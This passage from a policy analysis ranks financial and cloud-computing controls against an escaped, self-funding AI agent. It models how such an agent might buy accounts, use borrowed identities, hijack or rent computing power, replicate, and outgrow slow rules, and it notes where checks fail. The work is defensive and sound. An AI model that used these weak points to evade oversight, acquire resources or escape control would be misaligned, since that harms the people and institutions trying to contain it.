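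Concentration can help defenders too. If the ICIJ is right, one company could have stopped most of the Bybit money by freezing five accounts. After the later theft from Binance itself, Tether and Circle did more than 80% of the freezing, so if both had been slow that night, almost nothing else would have made up for it.

With the firms' permission, an assessor can measure correlated failure by sending the same test identities through all the checks and counting how many pass every check. In the example, if 5% of identities could pass every check, there would be only a 0.6% chance that none of 100 test identities did. Testing each firm with a different set of identities would not reveal correlated failure.

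The remedy is a check that relies on different evidence. For example, a cloud company can trace a customer's coins on the public ledger, where a borrowed passport doesn't help. If that check replaced one of the four and also passed one false applicant in ten, independently of the others, a false applicant's chance of passing all four would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Making the three remaining identity checks stricter might achieve much less, because the borrowed identity is genuine.

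### Would a capable enough agent defeat every check?

How much these controls help depends on the agent. Critics can argue that the controls don't matter, because a sufficiently capable agent could fool or bypass every check, and an agent able to escape from its developer may well be that capable. Defenders can reply that few agents will be that strong, and that even a strong one would lose time and leave evidence.

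The reply is strongest for agents that often fail online identity checks and barely cover their costs, as models up to 2025 did in tests. Ordinary checks can stop most attempts by such agents, and a modest fee or a month's delay can put a self-funding one out of business. Small errors also accumulate over long jobs, and each extra check adds another chance for error. Qu and colleagues consider this accumulation of errors a central obstacle to agents that support themselves.

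An agent about as skilled as a competent criminal gang will find somebody to sell it an account, as North Korea's remote workers show. But the controls still limit how large it can grow, because 10,000 chips would require either hundreds of cloud accounts or a purpose-built site, and both leave records that investigators could follow.

The critic is completely right about an agent that can break into well-defended computer systems whenever it needs to and stay there unnoticed. Such an agent could take computing power without paying, or alter the records that a bank or cloud company relies on. The software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos found and the break-in at Hugging Face suggest that today's strongest models may already have part of this ability. Staying hidden for months on machines whose owners are looking for intruders is a different skill, and nobody has shown publicly that an agent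 has it. If one does, computer security has to contain it, and financial controls could only restrict what it buys.

The most capable models tend to be the largest, so they need more hardware, which helps the defenders. For example, a hypothetical model with ten trillion parameters stored at half a byte each would fill 5 terabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model would need at least eight of these servers, which would cost about $138,000 a month in total. An agent that ran its own copy of such a model couldn't pass for a small customer at any one company. This advantage shrinks as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models and as newer chips come with more memory.

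The value of the delay that controls create depends on whether defenders or the agent use it better. An agent that starts on one server and doubles its server count every month would reach 1,250 servers in about ten months. If the controls slowed its doubling time to two months, it would need almost 21. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that METR's measurements suggest the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. In the extra ten months, defenders could gain tools that handle tasks about six times as long. The escaped agent would still have the model it left with, unless it stole a better one or found a company willing to sell it access. But another, stronger agent might escape in the same ten months.

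Qu and colleagues argue that even a few self-sovereign agents would matter, noting that early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) also looked like fringe problems. The comparison is a fair warning against complacency, but a botnet's power depends largely on how many machines it controls. Keeping an agent on ten servers instead of 1,000 would limit the harm it can do even if nobody found the last copy.

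### Which improvements to make first

The ranking below is based on how each control would affect different kinds of agents and how much it would burden everyone else. It is a judgement, since no one has tried any of these controls against a rogue agent.

| Improvement, in order | Who can order it | Who bears the burden | Effect on a thief | Effect on an honest earner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower cloud thresholds | The US Commerce Department for foreign customers; probably Congress for Americans | Cloud companies, resellers and renters of eight-GPU servers | Strong | Strong |
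| Quicker freezing | The US Treasury, courts and foreign regulators; issuers can also act unprompted | Issuers, exchanges and holders frozen by mistake | Strong for stablecoins | None until someone identifies its wallet |
| Rehearsed emergency powers | Finance ministries and central banks; legislatures for new powers | Staff at the firms and agencies that take part | Makes other controls faster | Makes other controls faster |
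| Shared fraud data | Legislatures and privacy regulators; some banks already share | People wrongly listed, especially victims of identity theft | Moderate | Moderate |
| Agent registration | Legislatures | Every business that serves agents | Small | Small |

Lower thresholds for checking cloud customers rank first because an agent that pays for its computing power has to rent or buy it, however it got the money. A full check on anyone who orders eight linked GPUs would cover even a single server, and in the earlier example it cost less than two days' rent per customer. Agents that hijack computing power would escape the check, as would those that buy from sellers the rule doesn't cover.

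American regulators may already have a way to reach some of those sellers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the November rule still applies to American chips after export, so a foreign data centre needs permission if it later sells large amounts of computing power to restricted companies. A customer check attached to the chips could reach foreign hosts in the same way. The rule would have to cover customers of every nationality, and its threshold would have to fall nearly a hundredfold, before it affected a small agent.

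The Commerce Department's authority to go that far is doubtful, since companies already have an argument for challenging the November rule in court. WilmerHale also reads the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to act. The Treasury also oversees sanctions and the anti-money-laundering rules, so it is probably the department best placed to combine controls on money with controls on computing power.

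Quicker freezing is cheap because the main issuers already have the technology. In the pessimistic case, if the frozen share rose from 3.5% to 44%, the thief could rent about 6,400 chips instead of 11,000. The main improvement would be a list of suspect addresses that issuers, exchanges and hosts receive within minutes and that investigators keep correcting. One wrong entry could cut an innocent person off everywhere at once, so the list would need a quick appeals process and an expiry date for unconfirmed entries.

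Rehearsals would cost the least and could start soonest. If 30 organisations each sent five people for two days, at $1,000 per person per day, an exercise would cost $300,000. Participants would practise deciding who calls the host, what evidence the host saves before it switches off a machine, who asks the issuer to freeze a wallet, and who reverses a mistake. EconoTimes reports that the G7 plans tabletop exercises on AI risks but has not set a date. Its finance ministers and central bank governors could add an escaped agent to the scenarios without any new law.

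New emergency powers to cut off accounts quickly are harder to judge, because they could also be used against lawful customers. But normal rule-making is too slow to replace them. The November rule gives data centres that already serve restricted companies 90 days to get a licence. That is reasonable for known businesses, but an agent that doubled in size every month would grow eight times larger in that time. Denton's suggestion that a central bank hold the emergency powers would suit payments better than cloud computing, over which central banks have little authority.

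Shared fraud data ranks below these because its effect depends on how many identities an agent can get, and because mistakes harm people who have already suffered identity theft. Congress could extend the existing bank provision to cloud companies, and competition authorities could state which exchanges of customer data they would allow.

Registration ranks last because a rogue agent would not register, although lawful agents may need a register for other reasons, such as settling payment disputes. Mao and colleagues discuss a less burdensome approach, which would regulate the company that runs the infrastructure as a cryptocurrency firm and make it responsible for identity checks on every agent it hosts. No country would have to license software, and regulators would have a company to fine. The approach would do little about an agent that rents an ordinary server and keeps its own wallet,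 unless regulators counted the server's owner as the operator, in which case the duty would amount to another form of customer check by cloud providers.
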